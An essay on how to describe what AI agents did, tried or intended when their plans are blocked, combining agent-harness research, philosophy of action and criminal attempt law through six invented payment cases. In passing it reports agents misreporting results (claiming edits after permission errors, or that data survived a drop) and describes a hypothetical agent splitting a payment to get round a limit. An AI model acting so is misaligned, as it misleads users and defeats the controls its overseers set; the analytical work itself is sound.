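# Attributing Intentions and Actions to AI Agents Whose Plans Are Blocked

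## How an AI agent's plan becomes an action, and where it can be blocked

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can request operations from software tools, read the results and request more. People use agents to write software, book travel and pay bills. An agent often writes a plan before it starts, and sometimes the plan fails for reasons outside the model: no tool can do the job, a permission check blocks it, a server is down, or the bank account turns out to be a test database. Investigators then have a written plan but no matching change in the world, and they have to decide whether the agent did anything, tried to, or intended to, or whether it only produced text. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have long asked such questions about people. For agents, the answers depend on some facts about how the software works.

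### The loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many things a harness determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the run recovers from failures and when it has to stop.

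In one pass through the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model responds with text, which may include reasoning and a stated plan, meaning whatever the agent writes that it will do. Some harnesses provide a special place for the plan. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes a tool for updating a task list. The model may then emit a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named tool with given arguments. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model writes that it will check the weather in San Francisco and then emits a request for a tool named get_weather, with the city and the temperature unit filled in. The harness runs the tool and adds the output, "15 degrees", to the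 conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and continues from there.

According to Bolin, a single turn can contain hundreds of these calls. The turn ends when the model stops making them and writes the report, which is its final message to the user, for instance that it has added the file the user asked for.

The model writes the sentence about checking the weather and then the request to get_weather, but only the request makes other software run. If the model had stopped after the sentence, no weather lookup would have happened. A tool call may also have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own text. For example, sending a payment has an effect, while looking up the temperature has no significant one.

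### Who writes which record

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the stated plan, the log and the report from real coding sessions. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the harness records tool calls and their results in the log. The log is therefore a useful check on the plan and the report, and both do differ from it. In their reports, the agents mentioned about one in eleven of the actions they had executed.

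The log still doesn't record effects, only that a call went out and what came back. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates what a process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports, and gives an example in which all three differ. A database migration script stops for confirmation before a destructive step, but the harness has closed the script's input, so no answer can arrive. The script falls back on its default, drops a database and exits with status 0, the conventional code for success. The log contains that success code, and the agent reports that the rows "are still present", so finding out what happened requires checking the database itself.

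The written reasoning also has gaps. In Codex, the readable part of the model's reasoning is a summary, accompanied by an encrypted block, so an investigator may not be reading the full reasoning. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long run the agent itself may be working from a summary of what it did earlier.

The model can find out less than the investigator can, because it receives only what the harness returns and can check further only by making another tool call. The harness usually returns text, and occasionally an image or a document. Anthropic notes that Claude never receives the code behind a developer's own tool, only the description and the result. The *Errors* page in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, advises developers to put any hint about recovery in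 the returned text, since "it is the only thing the model has to work with".

The model never sees some failures because the application around it handles them. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal to change that protocol, gives an example. A flight-booking tool rejects a departure date in the past. The explanation goes only to the application, so the model sends the same request three times. Someone who saw only the list of calls might take this for stubbornness.

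### How a plan gets blocked

A plan is blocked when a tool, a sandbox or the environment prevents its intended effect. A sandbox is a closed environment from which an agent's calls cannot, or are not supposed to, affect outside systems. Blocking can happen at almost any point in the loop.

A plan can be blocked because the tool it needs doesn't exist. The agent may then write its plan and stop, or it may emit a call anyway. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that have seen many calls to delete_file and then call an unregistered tool, wipe_disk, or that add an invented override flag to a real transfer_funds tool. An agent can also claim a result without making the call. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of business-software tasks, has a separate label for claimed actions that don't appear in the trace.

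Even when the tool exists, a rule can refuse the call. *AgentEval* (2026) summarizes this as "A requested action is not a committed effect." In one run, a request came from a caller named alice but named a different party, audit, as the one resolving the matter. The test environment refused it, and digests of the stored state before and after were identical.

A tool can also break and return an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment that deliberately produces such faults. Some are transient, such as a timeout or a locked database, and a retry succeeds half the time. Others persist no matter how often the agent repeats the call, so it has to find another route or give up. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a failure "loud" if it comes with an error message.

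Even when a tool call returns an error or times out, the action may have gone through, so a plan that looks blocked may not be. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a timeout can expire after the server has carried out the request. Lia and Dipta (2026) test this problem in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. The agent's write returns the same server error whether or not it went through, so an agent that repeats the call without checking may perform the write twice.

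The opposite case is a silent failure, a tool call that returns a success message although the intended effect did not occur. Yang and colleagues collected command-line invocations that stop to ask a question, and ran them with the input closed. Of 156, 18 exited with the success code without performing the requested action. A cleanup command for the container software Docker removed nothing, and a delete command that normally asks for confirmation deleted nothing. Closed input is not unusual, since seven of the eight harnesses they tested close it when no terminal is attached.

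Longer chains of software have the same weakness. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an invoice whose status should change from pending to paid. Even if the agent emits a correct operation, the connector dispatches it and the database returns success, this does not establish what lasting state the system ended up in.

A wrong reply differs from a missing effect, although neither is reported as an error. When Kraishan corrupts a tool's reply, for instance by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent, the environment stays exactly as a successful call would have left it, and only the agent's information is wrong. Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, also distinguish failures marked as errors from unusable results marked "ok".

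In another kind of blockage, every component works but the effect is simulated. Kraishan's tasks run on Python objects that stand in for a trading platform, a travel agency or a car, so an order to buy shares only changes variables. Kaynar and colleagues mention test environments in which a write does nothing. Containment can also be partial. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the harness's own shell tool, and tools from other servers need their own safeguards. One call in a session may run inside the sandbox while the next reaches a live system, and both results return to the same conversation.

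Finally, the harness can misread the call and do something the model did not request. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an account of building a harness for coding agents, gives the example of a call to replace a piece of text that occurs in several places. A naive editor changes every occurrence, and if it returns only "edit succeeded", the model has no sign that anything went wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a harness that types the agent's commands into a terminal that stays open. If a script prompts for input while a command is queued, the script can read that command as the response.

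### Six payment cases

Real examples differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, so the six below are invented variations on one transaction. In each, a user tells an agent to pay a supplier $2,000, but a company rule limits each payment to $1,000.

| Case | What the agent emits | What comes back | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | A statement that it will pay; it has no payment tool | Nothing | It stays put |
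| Rejected call | A call for $2,000 | A refusal | It stays put |
| Silent failure | A call for $2,000 | "ok" | It stays put |
| Pretend ledger | A call for $2,000, on a simulated ledger that it takes for real | "ok" | It stays put; the simulated balance changes |
| Real ledger | A call for $2,000, on a real ledger that it takes for simulated | "ok" | $2,000 goes to the supplier |
| Workaround | A call for $2,000, then two calls for $1,000 | A refusal, then "ok" twice | $2,000 goes to the supplier in two payments |

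The software enforces the limit only in the rejected call and the workaround. In the three cases between them, nothing checks the call for $2,000. These three can be hard to tell apart from the log, because the call and the reply may be identical in all of them. The cases differ in the bank balance, which somebody can inspect, and in what the agent took the ledger to be, which may not be recorded anywhere unless the agent wrote it down.

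The real-ledger case does not involve a blocked plan, but it is included because it reverses the mistake in the pretend-ledger case. The workaround is also not blocked in the end. Each of its two payments complies with the wording of the limit, but whether the two together respect the limit's purpose depends on why the company has the rule.

### Did, tried, intended

Whether the agent tried to break the payment limit is several questions in one, though most people who saw the log of the rejected call would probably say that it did.

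What the agent did depends on which calls it made and what effects they had. Checking the log and the ledger should settle most of this, but "it sent a request" and "it made a payment" are different descriptions, and the dispute may be over which one applies.

An agent attempts to bring about an effect when it takes a step for that purpose, whether or not the effect follows. So it may have tried even if the ledger is empty. A call doesn't prove that it tried, since the call might have had another purpose, such as finding out whether the limit was enforced. It is also unclear whether writing down a plan already counts as a step, and theories of trying in people differ on how little is enough.

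It is harder still to establish what the agent intended. The definition of an attempt already assumes an intention in the words "in order to", which is one reason the questions are hard to separate. A person's stated plan is usually decent evidence of their intentions, but an agent's is text from the same model that produces its tool calls and its report. It is an open question whether anything behind that text persists from one step to the next. Engineers tend to skip this question; for example, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* calls the mismatch between model and harness an "intent-execution gap", which presupposes that the model has an intent.

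How a safety test counts blocked actions affects its results. Lia and Dipta flag an agent that tries to write to an application outside its task, whether the write is refused or goes through. *AgentEval* warns that counting every proposal as an executed write misdescribes the run, and that a score based only on the final state omits the agent's recovery after a refusal. A rejected call could therefore raise the count under one rule but not under another, so a published rate of "violations" is hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule.

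*HINTBench* (2026) labels it as one kind of error when an agent with read-only access calls an editing tool, and as another when the agent receives a permission error and then tells the user that it changed a title. If an incident report merges the two, readers can't tell whether the agent chose the wrong action or misreported the result.

It can also be hard to tell who is to blame when an action fails. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that a harness update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. In a similar result from Yang and colleagues, changing only how the harness connects a program's input moved one model, Llama-3.3-70B, from seventh to third place among eight. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* argues that an agent can be wrong about the state of the world even when agent and tool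 each work correctly. If the supplier in the silent failure never gets its $2,000, the fault might lie with whoever built the payment tool, whoever built the harness, the model's developer or the user who asked for a payment over the limit. The agent's statement that it would pay does not help to choose among them.

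## What people have done when their action is blocked

People can also fail to carry out an action without noticing. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes the French doctor Landry on a patient who could no longer feel where his limbs were. The man could easily touch his thumb to each of his fingers with his eyes open. When he closed them, he could still move but couldn't tell how far a limb had gone, or whether it had moved at all. If Landry then prevented a movement, the man didn't notice and supposed the limb was where he had meant to put it.

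The astonished person in James's chapter is a boy whom the German doctor Strümpell examined; Landry mentions no surprise. Strümpell's team blindfolded the boy with a handkerchief and arranged his limbs in strange postures, and his face showed his amazement when they removed the blindfold. The boy also believed he was opening and closing his hand while someone held his fingers still.

James's explanation for such mistakes is that all our lives the decision to move has led to the feeling of having moved, so when no contrary sensation arrives, we imagine the usual one. Healthy people make the same error. If they bite on a piece of hard rubber with their back teeth, their front teeth seem to close, although they cannot.

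The agent in the silent failure resembles Landry's patient, except that the agent received an "ok", whereas the patient felt nothing and assumed that he had moved his limb. If the agent believes that it paid, it has better grounds for its belief than the patient had for his. Receiving a refusal, as in the rejected call, is more like feeling somebody grip one's arm. The plan-only case has no obvious counterpart here, because the patient tried to move his limb and the agent only wrote that it would pay.

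The patient didn't move his limb, but it seems wrong to say he did nothing. Most people would say he tried. Philosophers disagree about what this trying consists of and whether it also occurs when the limb moves as usual.

### Whether every action includes a trying

Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby hold that every intentional action includes a trying, however easy the action is. Philosophy of Brains' *Are you trying?*, a 2016 blog post, discusses their argument, which has roughly these steps:

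1. Any intentional action could fail. In O'Shaughnessy's phrase, no situation "bears a charmed life".
2. We can therefore imagine an onlooker who has reason to expect failure, and who says of the person acting, "He is trying to do it." That remark would be true.
3. The remark remains true if the action succeeds.
4. The onlooker's doubts are facts about the onlooker and add nothing to the action. So the person would have been trying even if nobody had doubted the outcome.

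Arthur Danto's example of a telephone call supports the third step. Someone dials Jones and gets no answer, then dials again and reaches him. The caller did the same thing both times, so if the failed call was an attempt to reach Jones, the successful one was too.

The usual objection is that we speak of trying only where there is doubt or difficulty. Wittgenstein remarked that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. It would also be strange to say that someone tried to toast his bagel if nothing was wrong with the toaster. O'Shaughnessy replies that a strange remark can be true. "The president is sober this morning" is odd to say out of the blue, but it is the correct answer to someone who claims that the president was drunk at breakfast.

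Philosophy of Brains doubts that the sentences about the president being sober and the man trying to toast his bagel are odd for the same reason. The first suggests that the president is drunk on other mornings, which would be shocking, whereas nobody would be shocked that a man usually toasts his bagel without trying to.

The reply about the president shows that a remark can sound odd and still be true, but the argument also needs its fourth step, which is open to question. Some words describe a thing partly by what an observer expects. A visitor is "unexpected" only relative to a host, so being unexpected isn't a feature of the visitor alone. If "trying" is a word of this kind, the onlooker's remark can be true without showing that all actions have an ingredient in common.

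The disagreement over whether every action involves trying matters less for describing blocked plans than for explaining what trying is. Even someone who reserves "trying" for doubtful or difficult cases can say the agent tried in both the rejected call and the silent failure, because something stood in the way each time. But if trying is a real component of every successful action, it should be able to occur alone, with no movement.

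Paralysis looks like a case in which people try to move but don't. *trying and mental causation* describes patients who learn that a paralysed or amputated limb never moved and insist that they at least tried to move it. O'Shaughnessy concludes that a visible movement is only the "surface tip" of an act of the will that reaches back into the brain. But James quotes a doctor, H. Charlton Bastian, who says that a man with paralysed legs reports only powerlessness, with no feeling of expended energy. *Trying and the Arguments from Total Failure* questions whether we understand what it would be to try with no bodily effect.

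Kirk Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a separate event of trying. On his account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". She might turn the handle or kick the door, and no further event of trying accompanies either. He supports this with a point about grammar: we can count a person's openings of a door, but "his tryings to open the door" isn't English.

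Ludwig imagines someone who is paralysed by a muscle relaxant she doesn't know she received, decides to raise her arm, and doesn't move a muscle. She counts as having tried because she began to execute her intention, which is a process in her and not a further action. Forming the intention is not enough if there can be a gap between forming it and carrying it out. The case seems to contradict the claim that trying to raise an arm involves doing something with the intention of raising it. Ludwig answers that "did something" covers more than actions, since sleeping and getting sunburned are also answers to "What were you doing?"

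Ludwig distinguishes trying to do something from preparing to do it by counting only steps that belong to the intended activity itself as trying. Moving paint from the can to the wall is part of painting a house, but someone who has only bought the paint and brought it home, intending to paint the house, is not yet trying to paint it.

On this account, the plan-only agent probably did not try to pay the supplier, even if it intended to. Writing the plan is at most like forming the intention, or like preparing to paint by buying the paint. If O'Shaughnessy is right, the missing call is weaker evidence that the agent didn't try, because it could have tried internally without making a call. But we couldn't tell from a written plan whether an agent had begun to pay or had only described paying.

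In the rejected call and the silent failure, the call is part of the activity of paying, so both agents tried to pay if they made the call for that purpose. But they might have had another purpose. Gilbert Harman argues that someone can try to defeat a nuclear plant's security system as a test, without intending to defeat it. Ludwig replies that "try" has two senses here. Trying the system means testing it, while trying to defeat it means having its defeat as a goal, and a tester may test the system by trying to defeat it. An agent that requests a $2,000 payment to find out whether the limit is enforced is testing the limit. It is also trying to pay $2,000 only if it has that payment as a goal.

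Whether the agent was trying may also depend on what it expected. McGinn, in *Trying*, holds that nobody can try to do what they believe is impossible. Ludwig thinks they can, for instance when someone heaves at a boulder to prove that it won't move. Suppose the agent had read the payment rule and was certain that the software would block the payment. If McGinn is right, it wasn't trying to pay, but on Ludwig's view it might have been, if it had some reason to go through with the attempt.

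### One event under several descriptions

In "Agency", first published in 1971 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) asks how an action is related to its results. He starts by saying that an event is a person's action if they did it intentionally under at least one description. In his example, an officer torpedoes a ship he takes for the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer didn't sink the *Bismarck* intentionally, but sinking it was his action because it was the same event as his attempt to sink the ship he took for the *Tirpitz*. If a wave had thrown him against the firing button, the ship would still have sunk, but the sinking would not have been his action.

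Davidson then considers a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. He concludes that the killing is the movement of her hand, described in terms of what it caused. It doesn't last until the king's death, because once she has moved her hand there is nothing left for her to do. Davidson generalizes this when he writes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a 1979 note he adds that the sentence is misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body.

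If this is right, the agents in the rejected call and the silent failure did the same thing as an agent whose payment goes through, which was to emit a call for $2,000. If the money arrives, we can also describe that call as paying the supplier. A block makes that description false but doesn't change what the agent did. Davidson treats mistakes in a similar way, since he counts a miscalculation as a calculation, though not the one the person wanted. The plan-only agent made no call, so its only action was writing some text.

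All this assumes that the agent does something intentionally under some description. Davidson notes a difference between people and objects that helps show how much this assumes. If a man intentionally moves his finger, flicks a switch and so alerts a prowler, we can say that he alerted the prowler. Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because we can stretch the description of the action to include its consequences. We also say that a ball broke a window, but we mean only that the ball's motion caused the breakage. "The agent paid the supplier" could be true in the same way, so someone can say it without taking a position on whether the agent has intentions or a mind.

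Another of Davidson's examples is a man who makes ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that he is, because he knows only that he is trying. Similarly, an agent could intentionally make a payment and be unsure that it had, for example when the request times out after the bank has processed it. In the silent failure, by contrast, the agent has reason to think that it paid but did not. Davidson's example also suggests that an agent that writes "I will try to pay" may intend the payment as fully as one that writes "I will pay".

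In *Action and Trying*, McGinn objects that Davidson draws the line between what we do and what is up to nature in the wrong place. The body is also part of nature, and it may not move when we try to move it. A paralysed man who tries to move his arm finds that he can't, much as he might find a weight too heavy to lift. McGinn suggests it would be more accurate to say that we never do more than try.

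A passage published on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) takes the opposite view. It treats hammering, skiing and walking as activities that extend beyond the body. Hammering is not just a bodily movement plus the hammer movement it causes, and walking needs a surface that also acts on the walker. Someone whose legs swing in mid-air is missing part of the activity of walking, not just its result. On this view, the agent in the silent failure would not have done what a successful payer does, because part of paying was missing. This seems more plausible for long tasks than for a single payment. When an agent repairs a program by running it, reading the errors and editing again, it is hard to say what the agent did without mentioning the program's responses.

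### A plan as a shopping list

Davidson credits Elizabeth Anscombe with reaching his conclusion about descriptions first. Her book *Intention* (1957) also contains an example that bears on stated plans. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two papers may end up with the same words on them. If both list "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective's record is wrong and he should correct it. It would be absurd for the man to settle the matter by changing his own list to "margarine", because his mistake, if he made one, was in what he did.

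Anscombe allows for another possibility. If someone goes shopping in Oxford with shark tackle on their list and comes home without any, the fault, if there is one, lies in having put it on the list, not in how they shopped.

The plan-only agent wrote that it would pay but had no payment tool, so its error was one of judgement in the plan, assuming it could have known which tools it had. The plan behind the rejected call was also faulty if the agent could have known about the limit. In the silent failure, neither the plan nor the call was obviously wrong, as when a shopper pays for butter and gets home with an empty box. What the shopper brings home doesn't match the list, but there need not be a mistake in the list or in what the shopper did.

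The comparison holds only if the agent's plan works like the shopper's list. The plan might instead be closer to the detective's record, but written in advance as a prediction of the agent's later output. The wording can't settle which it is, since "butter" looks the same on both papers, but the agent's response to a mismatch can help. If a call returns an error and the agent changes its next call to get the payment through, it is treating the plan as a list. If it simply rewrites the plan to match whatever happened, the plan resembles a record. Even this evidence is imperfect, because a sensible person also revises a list when the shop has no butter.

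### An action that never finishes

Michael Thompson points out in *Life and Action* (2008) that the progressive form of a verb can correctly describe an action that is never completed. If a bus hits a man halfway across the road, "he was crossing the street" is true even though "he crossed the street" is false. Thompson also thinks that an action under way explains its parts. Someone breaks eggs because he is making an omelette, and that is still the explanation if the gas fails and the omelette never gets made.

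Investigators can say "it was paying the supplier", which claims less than "it paid" and more than "it only sent a request". Suppose the agent looked up the invoice, found the supplier's account number and then made the payment call that the software refused. The description fits this sequence and explains why the agent looked up the account number, but it is less clearly true if the limit ruled out the payment from the beginning. Similarly, a man who walks confidently towards a river with no bridge may be on his way to cross it, but people will differ over whether he was crossing it.

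In the silent failure, the payment was under way until the "ok" arrived. The agent then had no reason to continue, so it stopped without finishing the payment or abandoning it. Later steps may also be affected, for instance if the agent closes the invoice because it takes the payment to be complete.

The plan-only case is the hard one for Thompson, because he is willing to count intending to do something as an early stage of doing it. On that view, an agent that really intends to pay could be on its way to paying before it makes any call. Anyone who finds this too generous will want at least one step after the plan. Either way, we cannot tell from the grammar whether the text expresses an intention at all.

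### Trying for something without intending it

On Ludwig's account, anyone who tries to do something intends to do it. Michael Bratman argued in 1984 that this is false, using an example that Ludwig describes and rejects. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each she has to guide a missile to a target. The games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, and hitting either one shuts down the other game. She knows this, but she aims at both because she wants to hit one of them.

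Bratman's argument starts from the claim that the player is trying to hit each target, since each one separately guides the movements of one of her hands. She is doing nothing irrational. If trying to hit a target required intending to hit it, she would intend to hit the left target and intend to hit the right one. Bratman holds that if it is rational to intend one thing and rational to intend another, it should be rational to intend both together. But it is not rational for her to intend to hit both, because she knows that this is impossible. So she can try to hit each target without intending to hit each. She intends to hit one or the other.

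Ludwig first replies that guiding a missile towards a target is not the same as trying to hit it. He changes the rules so that the player wins only if she hits both targets and loses if she hits just one. She still guides each missile separately, but she is trying to hit the pair, and hitting only one would not be a partial success. He also replies that tryings, like intentions, must be consistent because both aim to make the world fit their content. If it would be irrational to intend to hit each target, it would also be irrational to try to hit each.

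The changed rules show that the movement of each hand doesn't determine what the player is trying to achieve. The reply about consistency is less convincing, because it relies on what Bratman denies. If a person who has lost her keys uses two lock-picking methods at once, it seems natural to say that she is trying both, even if she knows that only one can open the door. But Ludwig can answer that she is trying to do only one thing, which is to open the door. The disagreement is then about how finely we should divide her goals.

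If Bratman is right, a call for $2,000 can be good evidence that an agent tried to make the payment but weaker evidence that it intended to. The agent in the rejected call might have written beforehand that it would ask the user what to do if the software refused. It would then have aimed at the payment when it made the call, without having settled on getting it through. Bratman's wider theory, which treats an intention as a commitment to a plan, explains why this difference should matter. If Ludwig is right, the agent intended the payment if it tried to make it, and the note about asking the user shows only what it would do next.

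The silent failure provides less evidence on this point, because the agent receives an "ok" before it has to show how it would deal with an obstacle. In the plan-only case, the agent may say something that sounds like an intention, but it makes no effort that the goal of paying could have guided.

### What a tool call corresponds to

These theories are about people, who act by moving their bodies. To apply them to an AI agent, we have to decide what part of human action a tool call corresponds to.

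A model's call might correspond to a bodily movement. James held that the will's only direct outward effects are movements of the body, and that everything else comes about through them. A model similarly produces effects outside its own text through its calls. Davidson interprets "bodily movement" broadly enough to include standing still, deciding and computing, which makes the comparison less strained. It doesn't matter much that the model can't see the machinery its call sets going. A person tying a shoelace usually can't describe what each finger is doing, but knows that he is moving his fingers in just the way needed to tie it.

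On this reading, the agent whose call was rejected completed an action, and only the result is missing. The same is true in the silent failure. This reading runs into difficulty because the model produces both its plan and its calls as text. If producing a call counts as a movement, producing a plan should too, so the plan-only agent has also moved, though not in a way that could make a payment. The plan and the call differ in how the harness treats them. A programmer could change the harness so that a sentence of the plan triggers the payment, and the same output from the model would then have a different effect.

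The call might instead correspond to a trying. If a trying is an inner event, as O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby hold, this can't be quite right, because the call is a product of the trying, as a muscle contraction is in a person. The log then contains at best a sign of what went on inside the model. To find out whether the plan-only agent tried, we would have to study the model's internal computation and know what to look for there. On Ludwig's account, the call is what the agent did, and the agent tried to pay if it made the call with the intention of paying, so there is no hidden event of trying to find. We therefore need to know the agent's intention to classify the rejected call and the silent failure, and once we know it, classifying them is easy.

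A call can also look like an instruction to someone else. The agent in the rejected call is then like a customer who asks a bank clerk for a transfer over the limit. She has asked for the transfer, and perhaps tried to get it made, but has not taken any money. In the silent failure, the clerk says the transfer has gone through but does not make it, and most of us would ask the clerk to explain. The plan-only agent is like a customer who has told a friend that she will go to the bank.

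Responsibility is harder to assign when another person carries out the act. In a note, Davidson imagines that Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and that Smith shoots him intentionally. Jones did not shoot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether we should say that Jones killed him. But Smith chose to fire, and a harness that passes on every well-formed call makes no comparable choice, so it seems no more a second party than a light switch is.

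For that reason, the bodily comparison fits best where the harness executes whatever the model outputs, and the comparison with an instruction fits best where a person has to approve the call. Both can occur in one run, as when an agent deletes a temporary file with an unreviewed command and then requests a $2,000 payment that needs a manager's signature. If the manager refuses, it is accurate to say that the agent asked for $2,000 and the manager said no. If a fixed check in the payment software refuses, the same call looks more like reaching for a door that turns out to be locked. Neither refusal shows whether the agent intended to break the company's rule.

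## Attempt, preparation and impossibility in law

Criminal courts have to describe unsuccessful actions whenever they try someone for an attempt. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to commit a crime and did enough towards committing it. In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* makes a person guilty of an attempt if, with intent to commit an offence, he does an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it.

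Exceeding a company's payment limit is not usually a crime, and an AI agent cannot stand trial. But we can see how the rules would classify the six payment cases by treating the limit as a criminal law and the agent as a person.

Intention often matters more for an attempt than for the completed crime. In *State v. Lyerla*, a South Dakota case, a man fired three shots at a truck after its driver goaded him. One shot killed the driver, and the others missed the two passengers. The state's supreme court held that he was guilty of murdering the driver, for which recklessness was enough, but could not be guilty of attempting to murder the passengers, because nobody can attempt a murder recklessly. So if a block prevents the harm, recklessness is no longer enough to convict, and the prosecution has to show what the person intended.

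### How much a person has to do

Lumen Learning's *8.1 Attempt*, part of an online law course, lists four tests that US courts use to decide whether a defendant's act counts as an attempt. Under the proximity test, a court looks at how much the defendant still had to do to complete the crime. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described the standard as "dangerous proximity to success". The defendant generally doesn't have to reach the last step, and some courts accept a greater distance from the completed crime if his intention is clear.

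Another test, which lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), requires the defendant's conduct to show the criminal purpose unequivocally, apart from anything he said about it. Under the probable desistance test, a court considers whether someone who had gone that far would probably have stopped voluntarily.

The fourth test comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for US states to adapt. Section 5.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose. vLex's *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that this moves the court's attention from what the person had left to do to what he had already done. The drafters thought that someone who acts on such a plan is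 dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if the crime is still some way off.

The plan-only agent fails the proximity test because it has not begun to pay and has no tool to pay with. Its written plan states the purpose very clearly, but a test of unequivocal conduct excludes such statements as evidence. The plan is probably not a substantial step either, because the drafters wanted the step to corroborate the purpose, and the plan only states it. If the agent had also looked up the supplier's account number, the case for a substantial step would be stronger, but still weak, since an agent might look that up for a payment within the limit.

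The rejected call comes much closer. The agent did the last thing it had to do, so it satisfies the proximity test if we count the steps left. If closeness means the likelihood of success, this is less clear, because the software would have refused the call every time. The Model Penal Code avoids this difficulty because its substantial-step test applies only to people who still have something left to do. Someone who has done everything he believes necessary falls under a separate clause, which covers acting with the purpose of causing a result "without further conduct on his part".

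However, the call is equivocal. It shows that the agent requested a $2,000 payment, but not that it meant to exceed the limit. An agent that had never read the rule, or one that was testing the software, would have made the same call. The plan would help a court decide between these explanations. If the plan is evidence of purpose at all, a court that refused to consider it would lose its best evidence.

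Human cases are no easier to classify. In *R v Geddes*, an English court accepted that a man wanted to kidnap a boy but acquitted him because his acts had been merely preparatory. The decision attracted heavy criticism. The 1981 Act leaves the jury to decide whether an act went far enough to be an attempt, so two juries could disagree about the same conduct without either misreading the law.

### Crimes that could not have happened

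Some attempts fail because the crime was impossible. In *People v. Lee Kong* (1892), a policeman had cut a hole in the roof of a building to watch Lee Kong gamble. Lee Kong knew about the hole and fired at the spot where he thought the policeman was, but the policeman had moved. The Supreme Court of California upheld his conviction for assault because his mistake about the policeman's location was no defence.

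A US military court followed the same reasoning in *United States v. Thomas* (1962). Two servicemen had intercourse with a woman they believed was unconscious, but she had already died. The court held them guilty of attempted rape because they had intended the crime and acted on that intention, and her death, which they didn't know about, could not excuse them.

Lawyers call these cases of factual impossibility, which is rarely a defence, and distinguish them from cases of legal impossibility, which traditionally is one. Suppose a traveller smuggles lace into a country, wrongly believing that it is banned there. In a sense he has tried to commit a crime, but bringing in lace is not one.

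It can be hard to say which kind of mistake someone made. In *State v. Guffey* (1953), the defendant shot a stuffed deer out of season, thinking it was alive. An appeal court overturned his conviction because shooting a stuffed deer is not an offence. But he was wrong about the deer, not about hunting law, much as Lee Kong was wrong about the policeman. Under the Model Penal Code, courts would treat the two cases alike, because they would judge conduct by the circumstances as the person believed them to be.

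English law on whether impossibility is a defence to attempt changed three times in the 1980s. In 1973 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had treated it as a defence. Parliament removed the defence in the 1981 Act, under which a person can be guilty of an attempt even though the facts make the offence impossible. Despite the Act, the Lords acquitted Mrs Ryan of attempting to handle stolen goods in *Anderton v Ryan* (1985). She had bought a video recorder that she believed was stolen, but there was no evidence that it was. Lord Bridge, who wrote one of the two leading opinions, reasoned that buying a recorder is "objectively innocent" and that only her mind was guilty. He worried about convicting a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking that he is stealing someone else's.

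A year later the House of Lords overruled that decision in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass the packages on. Customs officers arrested him at a railway station carrying one of the packages. He confessed that he had thought it contained heroin or cannabis, but a laboratory found only snuff or some similar harmless vegetable matter.

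Lord Bridge now argued that he had been wrong the year before. He reasoned that every failed attempt is objectively innocent under the criminal law, because no offence has occurred, and that only the person's intention makes it an attempt. His example was a man who stabs a bolster on his own bed. The man is attempting murder if he believes the bolster is his enemy, but he has done nothing wrong if he knows what it is.

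The Lords also considered distinguishing the two cases by the defendant's main purpose, an idea that had come up during argument in both. Mrs Ryan mainly wanted a cheap recorder, and her belief that it was stolen was incidental, whereas Shivpuri's whole purpose was to deal in smuggled drugs. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Hailsham, would have separated the cases in roughly this way. Lord Bridge replied that if the recorder really had been stolen, and she had known it, caring mostly about the price would not have excused her. That seems right as a reading of the Act, which tells courts to treat the facts as the defendant believed them to be. It still leaves the uncomfortable result that the man who takes his own umbrella is, in theory, guilty of attempted theft. The Law Commission, which had proposed the reform, had noticed such cases beforehand and supposed that nobody would prosecute them, but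 Mrs Ryan was prosecuted.

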